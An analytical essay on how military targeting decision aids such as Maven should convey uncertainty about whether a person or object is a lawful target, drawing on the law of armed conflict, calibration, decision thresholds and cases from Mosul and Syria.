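# How targeting decision aids should represent uncertainty about legal status

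## What the software recognises and what the law asks

A targeting decision aid is software that finds, ranks, describes or checks possible targets for the people who decide on attacks. Armed forces feed these programs satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intercepted signals, and many attach a score to each thing they detect. For example, a computer-vision model might draw a box around a building in a satellite photograph and label it "building" with a score of 98%. The label may well be correct, but an officer cannot learn from the score whether attacking the building would be lawful, because that depends on what people are using it for now, what its destruction would achieve and how many civilians the attack would kill.

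Object class is what a person or object is by type or appearance, such as a truck, a tank, a building or an adult. Legal status is whether forces may lawfully attack that person or object at a given moment under the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law). A camera records a good deal about class but, at best, only clues about status.

### What a targeting decision aid does

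Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divide the work of decision aids into describing, such as filtering and flagging intelligence; predicting, such as forecasting enemy troop movements; and recommending, such as nominating targets or proposing a course of action. One program may do any or all of these. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, so it will attack a civilian it mistakes for a fighter. The same mistake by a decision aid leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it.

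How much protection that person provides is debatable. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own deliberation. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, are more pessimistic. They argue, based on the Israeli military's reported use of such tools since October 2023, that decision aids now help identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

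The US military's Maven Smart System is a useful example because a fair amount about it is public. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* for the number of data sources used by the version at US Central Command, which was 179 in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly.

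Users of Maven see its output on a digital map display, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone feeds and put a yellow box around each potential target. The models also classify the objects and assign confidence scores to the detections, as the website Vision of Humanity describes. Human analysts then review and validate the labels. From the same screen, a user can select a detection, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. Since late 2024 the system has also included a language model, and commanders can ask for lists of targets by criteria such as "radar station", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

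*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the number of users had doubled since January. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. An assessment of earlier exercises, which CSIS quotes, found that a targeting cell of about 20 people could match one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

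CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or quality of judgment. Its figures support the claim about speed, but none of them measures how often a target turned out to be what the analysts took it for. In the CSIS account, analysts confirm labels, which name types of object. When an analyst agrees that the yellow box contains a truck, somebody still has to establish the truck's legal status some other way.

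### The rules on what forces may attack

The main written source of the law is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the treaty, but Schmitt and Schauss (2019) note in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that it accepts most of the provisions on targeting as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Both writers are current or former military lawyers, and many of the examples below come from their article.

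Under the basic rule of distinction, forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object that meets only one of these conditions remains civilian.

There are four ways for an object to make the contribution:

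- Nature: the thing is military in itself, like a tank.
- Location: its position matters to military operations, as with a bridge on an army's route.
- Use: someone is using it for military ends at present.
- Purpose: someone will use it for military ends in the future.

Use and purpose are the hardest criteria to apply, since any object can meet them. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a house where fighters once stored weapons. To treat it as a target, the attacker has to know that the fighters are still using it or are going to, because past use is not enough.

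Schmitt and Schauss call the requirement of a definite advantage "oft-neglected". They give the example of a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross one day. It is clearly a bridge, and the troops will clearly use it, but destroying it might make no meaningful difference to what the enemy can do. Legal status can also change over time. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that things military by nature are unlikely to change status, while a bridge or a mobile-phone tower may stop being a military objective when circumstances change.

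Some objects have further protection. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) lists medical units as specially protected, including hospitals, blood transfusion centres and medical depots, whether military or civilian, fixed or mobile. An army field hospital therefore may not be attacked, even though soldiers run it and army trucks are parked outside. Additional Protocol I also restricts attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe losses among civilians.

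The categories for people are different, and appearance is an even poorer guide to them. Members of a state's armed forces, except medical personnel and chaplains, are combatants, and the enemy may attack them whatever they are doing. Everyone outside the armed forces and organised armed groups is a civilian. The law protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

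Neither the Geneva Conventions nor their protocols define direct participation. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out the Red Cross's reading, which is influential but not binding. An act counts only if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. There must be a direct causal link between the act and the harm. And the act must be designed to help one side at the expense of another. Preparing for a specific act counts as part of it, as does travelling there and back, after which the civilian's protection returns.

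Members of organised armed groups do not regain protection from attack so easily. On Melzer's reading, a person whose continuous function is to fight remains open to attack for as long as he has that function. Two men who fired on a patrol last week and are now asleep at home could look identical from the air. If one acted on his own and has gone back to his farm, he is a civilian and nobody may attack him, but if the other is a standing fighter in an armed group, the enemy may attack him in his bed.

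Any fighter can also become hors de combat (out of the fight) by being in the enemy's power, clearly expressing an intention to surrender, or being unable to defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. They are then protected unless they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Military medics similarly lose their protection if they commit hostile acts outside their medical role.

Even when a target passes all this, proportionality forbids attacking it if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In a Lieber Institute post, Trumbull compares an enemy tank in an open field with the same tank driving through a city. The tank's class and legal status are the same in both places, but attacking it may be lawful in the field and unlawful in the city.

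Finally, the rules on precautions in attack require forces to take constant care to spare civilians. The people who plan or decide on an attack have a separate legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective without special protection. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that they were wrong about the target or that the harm would be excessive. Where several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least.

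### From pixels to status

Determining a building's legal status from an image requires several separate inferences. The table lists them for the building in the satellite photograph.

| Step | Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Is this a building? | The image |
| Identity | Which building is it? | Accurate coordinates, maps, address records |
| Function | What do people normally do there? | Lists of schools and clinics, signs, local knowledge, who comes and goes |
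| Present use | Is anyone using it for military ends now, or about to? | Recent surveillance, intercepted messages, informants |
| Legal test | Does it contribute effectively to military action, and would destroying it bring a definite advantage now? | All of the above, plus knowledge of the enemy's operations and the attacker's own plans |

Only the first row is about what the object looks like. A sharper camera or a better vision model improves that answer, and may help a little with function, since a playground or an ambulance bay is visible from above. It does very little to establish present use, because aerial images don't show weapons stored in a cellar.

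Elementary probability makes the point precise. Evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis by a factor that statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

The label "building" is good evidence that an object is a building, but it does not change the probability that fighters are using it. The model applies the label to about 98% of the buildings that fighters use and about 98% of those they do not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of military use stay the same. If fighters are using 10 of the 1,000 buildings in a town, the probability that any given one is in military use is 1% before the model runs (the base rate) and 1% afterwards.

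When an analyst has separate evidence for each step, the probabilities multiply. In an invented example, a record describes a certain workshop and an informant reports fighters there. The analyst is 98% sure of looking at a building, 95% sure that it is the one in the record, 90% sure that the record gives its function correctly, and 60% sure that the informant's report still holds. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps being right. The chance that all four hold is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 50%. Such a product can never be higher than its lowest factor. Raising the 98% to 100% would add only about one percentage point.

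For some classes of object, correct recognition settles most of the question of legal status. A working tank in enemy hands is military by nature, as are the radar stations on a commander's target list. Even then, the recogniser's errors matter. Trumbull's Lieber Institute post describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that searches for armoured vehicles. In tests it recognises 99% of them, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In a search area with ten armoured vehicles and a hundred school buses, it would on average correctly detect 9.9 vehicles and wrongly flag 10 buses, so about half of its detections would be buses.

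Trumbull's proposed remedy is to restrict the weapon's use. The operator could send it out at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park. These measures change what the weapon encounters and how much harm a mistake would do, but they don't improve the recognition software. To apply them, the operator has to know things about the area that the image doesn't show.

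For people, the inference from recognised class to legal status takes just as many steps, and the class is weaker evidence of that status. Schmitt and Schauss describe someone walking towards an insurgent base camp with a weapon. He may belong to the group, or he may carry the weapon because the area is lawless and he is afraid of robbers. They also describe a person digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. A model could label either image perfectly ("adult with rifle", "adult digging") without resolving whether the person is a lawful target.

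### Doubt about facts, about terms and about values

Unlike the other questions in the table, the one in the last row cannot always be answered by gathering more information. It involves three kinds of doubt that are worth distinguishing.

Factual doubt is doubt about what is or will be the case, such as whether the shape in an infrared image is a military or a civilian vehicle, whether the fighters have left a house, or whether the enemy will need a bridge. Probability is well suited to these questions because they have answers, whether or not anyone knows them, and more evidence brings an observer closer to those answers.

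Doubt can also concern what a legal term covers. Suppose an intelligence service knows everything about a man who cooks for an armed group and never fights. On the Red Cross's reading in Melzer, he has no continuous combat function, so he is a civilian unless he directly participates in some specific act. Schmitt and Schauss hold, with the US Defense Department and many other commentators and states, that any member of an organised armed group is open to attack. No surveillance could settle this disagreement, because it is about the law rather than the facts about the cook. Schmitt and Schauss report a similarly heated debate over how long "for such time" lasts.

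Developers who wanted a model to output "lawful target" would have to train it on labelled examples, and whoever labelled them would have to decide whether the cook was a lawful target. A model trained on the broad reading might give him 95% and a model trained on the narrow one 5%, with no factual error in either. The difference would come from the labellers' legal position, but the officer would see only the score. One could estimate a genuine probability that a particular court would adopt one reading, but that would be a forecast of the judges' decision and would add no information about the cook.

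Doubt about values arises above all in proportionality. How many civilians an attack would probably kill is a factual question, and although it is hard, some estimates are better than others. Further observation could not settle whether that number is excessive for the sake of one command post. Trumbull's Lieber Institute post describes this as an evaluative judgment that the law requires humans to make and does not let them delegate to machines. Two conscientious commanders could agree on every estimate and still decide differently. Schmitt and Schauss write their approach to targeting under uncertainty as mathematical formulae to show how the considerations depend on one another. They warn expressly that reducing decisions to mechanical calculation would "badly distort" their intent.

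One case may involve all three sources of uncertainty. With the man digging by the road, the factual question is what he is burying, the legal question is when his participation begins and ends, and the judgment is whether killing him is worth the risk to the family in the next house. A single score would not show which of these the uncertainty came from, and each has a different remedy. More surveillance helps with the facts, a legal adviser or a settled national position helps with the legal terms, and someone with the authority to decide must weigh the lives at risk against the military advantage.

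For the factual part, a probability of legal status would describe what an observer knows about an object. The object itself either is a military objective at a given moment or is not, and the law has no category for objects that are 70% military. Two observers with different evidence can therefore reasonably hold different figures for the same building, and one observer's figure can change overnight while the building stays as it was. The building's status can also change while the figure stays the same, as when fighters move out and an analyst who has not heard about it keeps the old figure.

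Legal status depends on the facts, but the law judges attackers on what they knew or reasonably should have known. As Trumbull explains in the Lieber Institute post, the law does not impose strict liability for every civilian death, but requires reasonable, good-faith assessments of the information available. A commander can therefore hit a civilian building without breaking the law if the mistake was reasonable. In case of doubt, forces must presume that a person, or an object normally in civilian use, is civilian, though states and scholars disagree about how much doubt triggers this presumption.

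### What a score has to satisfy to be a probability

A confidence score is the number a model attaches to its output. In many image classifiers, the last step converts the model's internal values to numbers between 0 and 1. These scores look like probabilities, but the conversion does not guarantee that outputs scored 0.9 will be correct about 90% of the time.

Whether they do is a matter of calibration. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a score *s*, the share in which it is right equals *s*:

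P(correct | score = *s*) = *s*, for every value of *s*

One can test this by collecting, for example, 1,000 detections with scores close to 0.9 and having people check whether each is correct. The model is calibrated at that level if about 900 are correct, and overconfident if only 700 are. Calibration is also different from accuracy. In a town where 1% of buildings are in military use, a program that gave every building a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell one building from another.

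Any such result holds for the conditions of the test. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book *Project Maven*, describes the book's example of models whose success rates fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. These success rates do not show whether the models' confidence scores fell too. If the scores did not fall, a detection with a score of 70% in the Philippines would have been right about three times in ten.

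Calibration also applies only to the question tested, so a model calibrated for "building" has not been shown to be calibrated for "building in military use". Testing a score for legal status would require a large set of cases in which the true status at the time was known. Such cases are much harder to obtain than labelled photographs, because an investigator has to find out who was in the building on a certain day and what they were doing, sometimes after the strike has destroyed the evidence. Where lawyers disagree about a term, there is also no agreed answer to score the model against.

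Even a perfectly calibrated probability does not show how much evidence supports it, how recent that evidence is or how independent the sources are. Suppose two buildings each have a 70% chance of being in military use. The first estimate is based on a single informant's report from three months ago, and the second on a week of drone video, intercepted calls and two informants who do not know each other. A day's surveillance could easily move the first estimate to 10% or 95%, but would probably move the second much less.

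The number of sources is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. If five of Maven's 179 data feeds repeat an entry from one old database, they amount to one piece of evidence, and an analyst who counts them as five will be too confident. Old entries can also be wrong because a building's function can change without its record being updated, as in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) connects intelligence analysis to three legal duties: deciding that a target is a military objective, assessing proportionality and taking effective precautions. Weak analysis can therefore undermine all three, however well the vision model scores.

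Evidence quality matters in practice because the attacker has a duty to verify the target. For the building with the lone informant, another day of watching may be feasible and would probably change the estimate, so the attacker has a legal reason to wait. For the other building, there may be little left to learn, in which case the commander has to decide using the 70% estimate.

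## How much doubt forbids an attack

Suppose a commander has made every feasible check and is left with a 70% estimate that a building is in military use. Whether the remaining 30% forbids the attack depends on how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. The states that drafted the rule never settled that threshold.

### The rule and whom it binds

Additional Protocol I has two provisions on doubt. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) concerns objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, attackers must presume it is not. A bridge does not clearly fall within this wording, though Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks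 on objects the article does not cover.

In practice, the duty to verify in Article 57(2)(a) comes first. It requires only what is "feasible", meaning what is practicable in the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. If doubt remains after verification, the presumption of civilian status applies.

The Protocol binds 174 states but not the United States, so for American forces the question is whether the presumption is also customary law. In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), Michael Schmitt argues that it is. He cites a 2004 appeal judgment of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal for persons and, for objects, a protocol on mines with identical wording, which the United States joined in 1999 after its government had told the Senate that the obligation was already customary. Other authorities treat persons and objects differently. The Tallinn Manual 2.0,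 a restatement of the law on cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed the presumption for persons was custom but could not agree about objects. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine included a presumption for objects but none for persons.

The drafting history gives little guidance on how much doubt forbids an attack. At the 1974–1977 conference that negotiated the Protocol, Australia proposed that the presumption should last until a person's status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted it to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The delegates rejected both amendments. A commentary by three participants, Bothe, Partsch and Solf, sets only a minimum standard by ruling out attacks based on mere speculation.

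### Two houses in Mosul

On 21 September 2015, coalition air strikes destroyed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four family members. *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, by the legal scholar Adil Haque in Just Security, examines the coalition's partly redacted report on the attack. Intelligence reports, the latest from August, had indicated that Islamic State was using a building next to the houses. The buildings shared a single access road, so analysts thought they might be connected. Drone footage, totalling 95 minutes over three days, then showed unarmed men opening and closing a gate for cars. The analysts took this for "access control" at a military site. They saw no weapons but did not count that against their theory, because Islamic State tended to hide weapons at its headquarters.

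Haque objects that people at an ordinary home also open the gate for visitors. That gives the gate footage a likelihood ratio of about 1. The drones also saw no women or children, which may have been some evidence that the target was not civilian, though probably not much after an hour and a half. The investigators nonetheless wrote that the footage had provided "a level of confidence". Haque takes verification to mean looking for evidence that would be surprising if the target were civilian, and nothing in the report suggests that more surveillance was infeasible. The coalition concluded that the strike was lawful. Haque disagrees, based on the facts disclosed, but accepts that the redactions prevent a definite verdict.

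### Rival readings of "doubt"

On the strictest reading, any real doubt triggers the presumption. The Netherlands instructs its forces to give a person the benefit of the doubt if there is "any uncertainty", pending proof to the contrary. Spain and the Special Court for Sierra Leone have taken similar positions. Schmitt calls such claims unrealistic and says the drafters never intended them. Read literally, the Dutch standard would protect almost anyone out of uniform, because an attacker can rarely rule out every innocent explanation.

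France and the United Kingdom apply the presumption of civilian status only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available. They add that the presumption does not override the commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. A patrol that may be about to come under fire can therefore act on weaker evidence than a planner who has a week to decide.

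Another approach fixes a level of certainty for each kind of target. Geoffrey Corn, whose proposal Schmitt and Schauss describe, borrows the levels from American law on police searches. Corn would require reasonable suspicion for enemy military personnel and equipment, probable cause for objects normally in civilian use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who seem to be taking part in hostilities. For unconventional targets away from active fighting, Corn would require something like clear and convincing proof. This scheme would be fairly easy to program, since each category has its own standard. But an analyst would first have to put the target in the right category, and the doubt is often about which category it belongs to.

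The Red Cross and many military lawyers let the required certainty vary with the circumstances. In Melzer's guidance for the Red Cross, these include the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake would do to either side. In a Harvard-sponsored expert manual on air and missile warfare, the test is whether there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hold back. This test does not specify how sure a reasonable attacker would want to be.

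Haque tests the Mosul strike against the any-doubt, substantial-doubt, Red Cross and reasonable-attacker readings and finds it fails all of them. The choice of reading matters more when the evidence is fairly good. If a commander is 90% sure that a valuable target is lawful, the Dutch standard forbids the attack, while the Red Cross approach may allow it if there is no time to learn more.

### The American position

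The first edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, published in 2015, stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status for persons or objects. Commanders had to decide in good faith and could not attack on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, by Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts in Articles of War, quotes the Manual's original reasoning that a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians and undermine respect for the law. The concern was presumably that fighters would gain more by posing as civilians. Haque found that the 1,236-page Manual never discussed the duty to verify targets.

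The Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, revised section 5.4.3.2 of the DoD Law of War Manual on 11 July 2023, according to Articles of War's *A Welcome Change to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023). Commanders must now presume that persons and objects are protected from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. They may attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and meet their other duties to reduce the risk to civilians. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a wrong decision, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Krass also added a section on verification, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

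Under the revised text, a commander who has no information about a person's status must presume that the person is a civilian. A decision aid that starts every unknown adult at a 50% probability of being a civilian would therefore have the wrong default, even if its designers meant 50% only as a neutral starting point.

Duke University's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the revision could endanger both civilians and troops. Schmitt supports the revision but concedes that it might make troops overly cautious. In practice, Schmitt says, attackers ask whether the target is lawful, and few think about rebutting a presumption.

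Section 5.4.3.2 seems not to have been amended in 2025 or 2026, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) still cites the July 2023 edition. The institutions that support the rule have changed much more. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm to civilians. In August, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that the Pentagon might partly restore its civilian-harm programme. The presumption has little effect unless somebody raises the doubt, and these changes removed some of the people best placed to raise it.

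Governments can also require more certainty as policy than the law demands. At the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, US forces had to obtain "positive identification", which their rules of engagement defined as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military target. In 2013 the White House set a higher standard for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It required "near certainty" both about the target and that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. This standard later ceased to apply in Somalia.

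Neither phrase has an official numerical value. If near certainty meant 95% on each point, and the two points were independent, the chance of both holding would be about 90%. Schmitt and Schauss dislike the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed legal threshold, and they think none exists. They also warn that commanders can mistake a policy requirement for a legal one. An aid that displays "PID met" would invite this confusion unless it also displayed whose standard it applied.

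### Schmitt and Schauss's sliding scale

For Schmitt and Schauss, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They take the idea from proportionality, where a large military advantage can justify more civilian harm than a small one. On their approach, an attack passes the identification step if

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

On the left is the value of the military effect that the attacker wants, multiplied by the probability of achieving it. On the right is the value of the harm done if the supposed target turns out to be civilian, multiplied by the probability of that harm. The two probabilities break down further:

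P(effect) = P(right target) × P(strike succeeds) × nexus

P(harm) = P(wrong target) × P(strike succeeds)

A strike succeeds, in this sense, if it kills or destroys whatever is there. The nexus is how closely that death or damage is tied to the wider effect. Schmitt and Schauss use the example of an insurgent commander who may be inside a building. Live video of him entering makes P(right target) higher than an informant's report from several days ago would. A concrete building may lower the chance that the strike kills him. If his group would soon find an effective replacement, the nexus is weak, unless the attacker needs only a short disruption.

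Suppose the attacker is 70% sure that the commander is inside, the bomb has a 90% chance of killing whoever is there, and the nexus is 0.5. Then P(effect) is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.315, and P(harm) is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. The attack passes if the attacker values the disruption at more than about 0.86 times the harm of killing the wrong people. These figures are invented. Schmitt and Schauss don't think anyone could measure the values precisely, but they think competent commanders have a sense of how much a target matters and how likely an operation is to work.

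An attacker who passes this step must still use every feasible means of resolving any doubt about the target that is more than speculative. Schmitt and Schauss consider a precaution infeasible only when its military disadvantages, weighted by their probability, are excessive compared with the risk to civilians. Some commentators hold that any added danger to the attacking force makes a precaution infeasible, a position Schmitt and Schauss call extreme.

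Proportionality is a separate test of the harm to bystanders. Schmitt and Schauss multiply each possible harm by its probability, add up the results, and ask whether the total is excessive compared with the value of the attack's intended effect multiplied by its probability. Most of the Tallinn experts rejected this discounting. They held that an attacker must count a harm in full if it is reasonably expected and leave it out if it is speculative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that ten civilians are in the next building, and the strike would kill anyone there. Schmitt and Schauss would count two expected deaths. The Tallinn majority would count ten or none, depending on whether 20% is enough for a reasonable expectation. A decision aid that reports only "expected civilian deaths: 2" follows Schmitt and Schauss's method and omits the figures a commander would need to apply the majority's.

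### The arithmetic of a threshold

Decision theory offers a simpler version of the sliding scale. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a lawful target, C the cost of wrongly attacking a civilian, and M the cost of wrongly sparing a fighter. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × M. Attacking is cheaper when

*p* > C / (C + M)

Schmitt and Schauss's inequality reduces to this formula under two assumptions. The first is that the strike is equally likely to kill whoever is there, so that probability appears on both sides and cancels. The second is that the nexus is 1. The inequality then becomes *p* × V(effect) > (1 − *p*) × V(harm), where V(harm) is C and V(effect) is M.

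| C compared with M | Attack only if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 9 times | 90% |
| 19 times | 95% |
| 99 times | 99% |

A weaker nexus raises the probability required for an attack. If C is nine times M and the nexus is 0.5, the required probability is about 95%, because killing the right man would achieve only half as much.

The formula compares attacking now with never attacking, although the commander can often wait and look again. If C is nine times M and *p* is 92%, just over the threshold, attacking now has an expected loss of 0.08 × 9, or 0.72 times M. A further look that settled the question would remove this loss, so it would be worth taking as long as the loss from the delay was less than 0.72 times M. At 99%, the limit is only 0.09 times M. More information is therefore worth most close to the threshold, which is also where a display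 that switches from "hold" to "attack" would be most misleading.

### Haque's objection

The first row of the table shows that the formula favours attacking someone who is 90% likely to be a civilian if the suspected leader is important enough. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects that balancing has this result in a wide variety of situations. Balancing treats killing a civilian and failing to stop a fighter as harms of the same kind. Haque thinks that killing an innocent person is morally worse than letting one die, and that killing someone intentionally is worse than killing them as a side effect. A soldier who shoots a man because he is probably worth shooting intends to kill him, even if the man turns out to be a civilian.

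Haque would therefore require, at a minimum, that the attacker reasonably believe the person is a combatant, whatever the military value of the attack. In a later version of this rule, which Schmitt and Schauss summarise, reasonable belief requires evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence for civilian status and is also weighty and reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. A 70% estimate based on one old report from an informant might pass the first test and fail the second.

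Above the minimum, Haque also uses a sliding scale, but a steeper one. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If he reasonably believes they are about to attack a substantially greater number of people, he may shoot. If they threaten only a comparable number, he must be reasonably confident. If they pose no immediate threat, he must be reasonably convinced they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest level.

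Schmitt and Schauss reply that their balancing is closer to existing law and that Haque brings in ideas from outside it. Neither this reply nor their warning against using the formulae mechanically deals with the case of a person who is 90% likely to be a civilian. They accept that a very valuable target may justify an attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification". Their ban on speculation would not always rule out such an attack, since solid evidence can support a 10% probability that someone is a lawful target.

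Schmitt had endorsed a better answer in a 2016 article with Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, which urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status at least where the preponderance of evidence supported that status or the officer was not "fairly confident" that the person was a lawful target. This comes close to Haque's minimum. The Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 *Galić* judgment also forbids attacking a person when it is not reasonable to believe that he is a combatant. It is hard to see how evidence could "indicate" a military objective, as the revised US Manual requires, while leaving the person 90% likely to be a civilian. The law is probably best read as setting a sliding scale of required certainty, with a minimum that applies however valuable the target is.

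The minimum level of certainty is still disputed. *Deontological Distinction in War* criticises Haque and proposes a lower minimum, a preponderance of the evidence, partly because a test based on beliefs creates conceptual and practical problems. It also argues that adding the difference between killing and letting die above the threshold counts the same consideration twice. On this view, 51% could be enough to meet the minimum. Haque's minimum requires a clear margin and reliable evidence, so it would rule out many attacks that a bare preponderance would allow.

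### Why lawyers distrust the formula

Many lawyers reject C/(C + M) as a statement of the law, even if they accept that the required certainty should vary. No agreed unit exists for comparing a family in Mosul with the disruption of an enemy headquarters. Courts ask whether the attacker's belief was reasonable in the circumstances, and an attacker could not show that with a ratio he chose himself. The formula also leaves out the quality of the evidence.

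Sari adds that the duty to verify attaches to the particular person or object that forces are going to attack, and that knowledge about a category does not satisfy it. In the *Strugar* case, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the Yugoslavia tribunal looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, its appeals chamber refused to judge attacks by the general character of the zones where they took place. By the same logic, even if a model has been right about 90% of the people it flags, that does not verify the status of the next person. Someone still has to ask what is known about that person and whether any of it suggests that he or she is among the other 10%.

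The formula is more useful in reverse, to work out what someone else's threshold implies. If the score is a calibrated probability of lawful status, designers who set an aid to recommend targets at 80% have in effect decided that wrongly killing a civilian is four times as bad as wrongly sparing a fighter. Raising the threshold to 90% changes the ratio to nine. Among 1,000 people who each score exactly 80%, about 200 would be civilians, compared with about 100 among 1,000 who score 90%, though the change looks like a technical adjustment in the settings menu. Israeli officers reportedly lowered such a threshold in Lavender, a system that scored people as suspected members of armed groups.

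A fixed threshold also applies the same ratio to everyone. It treats a senior commander like a junior fighter, and a man preparing to fire a rocket like a man whom drones could safely follow for another week. Schmitt and Schauss disagree with Haque about a great deal, but all three would want different levels of certainty in these cases. The officer who receives the finished list cannot tell who scored 81% and who scored 99%, or who fell just below the threshold.

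### Who has to resolve the doubt

Article 57 places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A software engineer who chose a cut-off two years earlier is not usually one of them, and cannot know how urgent the attack is or whether a drone is free to take another look. Sari, writing about autonomous weapons, divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal character and establishing that this is the particular target in question. The division is also useful for decision aids. Software can do much of the gathering and can flag stale or duplicated reports. The planner or commander still needs enough of the underlying evidence to make the legal judgment and to order more checking.

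If the aid doesn't show that evidence, it can also be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose an informant's report that a family has moved back into a house is in the database, but the commander's screen shows only "91%". The commander may then attack in good faith. The British and French wording covers information "reasonably available", so an investigator could argue that the report counted because the commander could have opened it with one more click. Whatever a court decided, the commander had the duty to resolve the doubt but would not have known about it in time.

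An aid therefore has to pass on the doubt in a form that the commander can act on. For the houses in Mosul, a short statement would have been more useful than a high confidence score: Islamic State was reported in the neighbouring building in August; the link to these houses is a shared road; 95 minutes of video show no weapons and nothing unusual for a family home; further surveillance is feasible. The obvious next step for a commander who read that would have been to keep watching.

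## Vehicles and people seen from the air: Syria, Somalia and Ukraine

The analysts who watched the houses in Mosul could have kept watching, but US forces had much less time at Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. On the night of 26 October 2019, they were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when a van came up the road. A helicopter opened fire about a minute after troops saw it. The attack killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says the three had been working at an olive press and the cousins were driving him home.

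AI's reported role in the attack became public only in 2026. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed while most US surveillance was trained on the compound. The ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi takes this vehicle to be the Qurmos' van. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the Pentagon's confidential file on the attack, which the broadcaster sued to obtain. The article does not mention AI, and in its timeline troops see the van for themselves at 11:26 pm. If both accounts are accurate, Maven may only have drawn attention to the van a little sooner, and it is unclear whether that changed the outcome.

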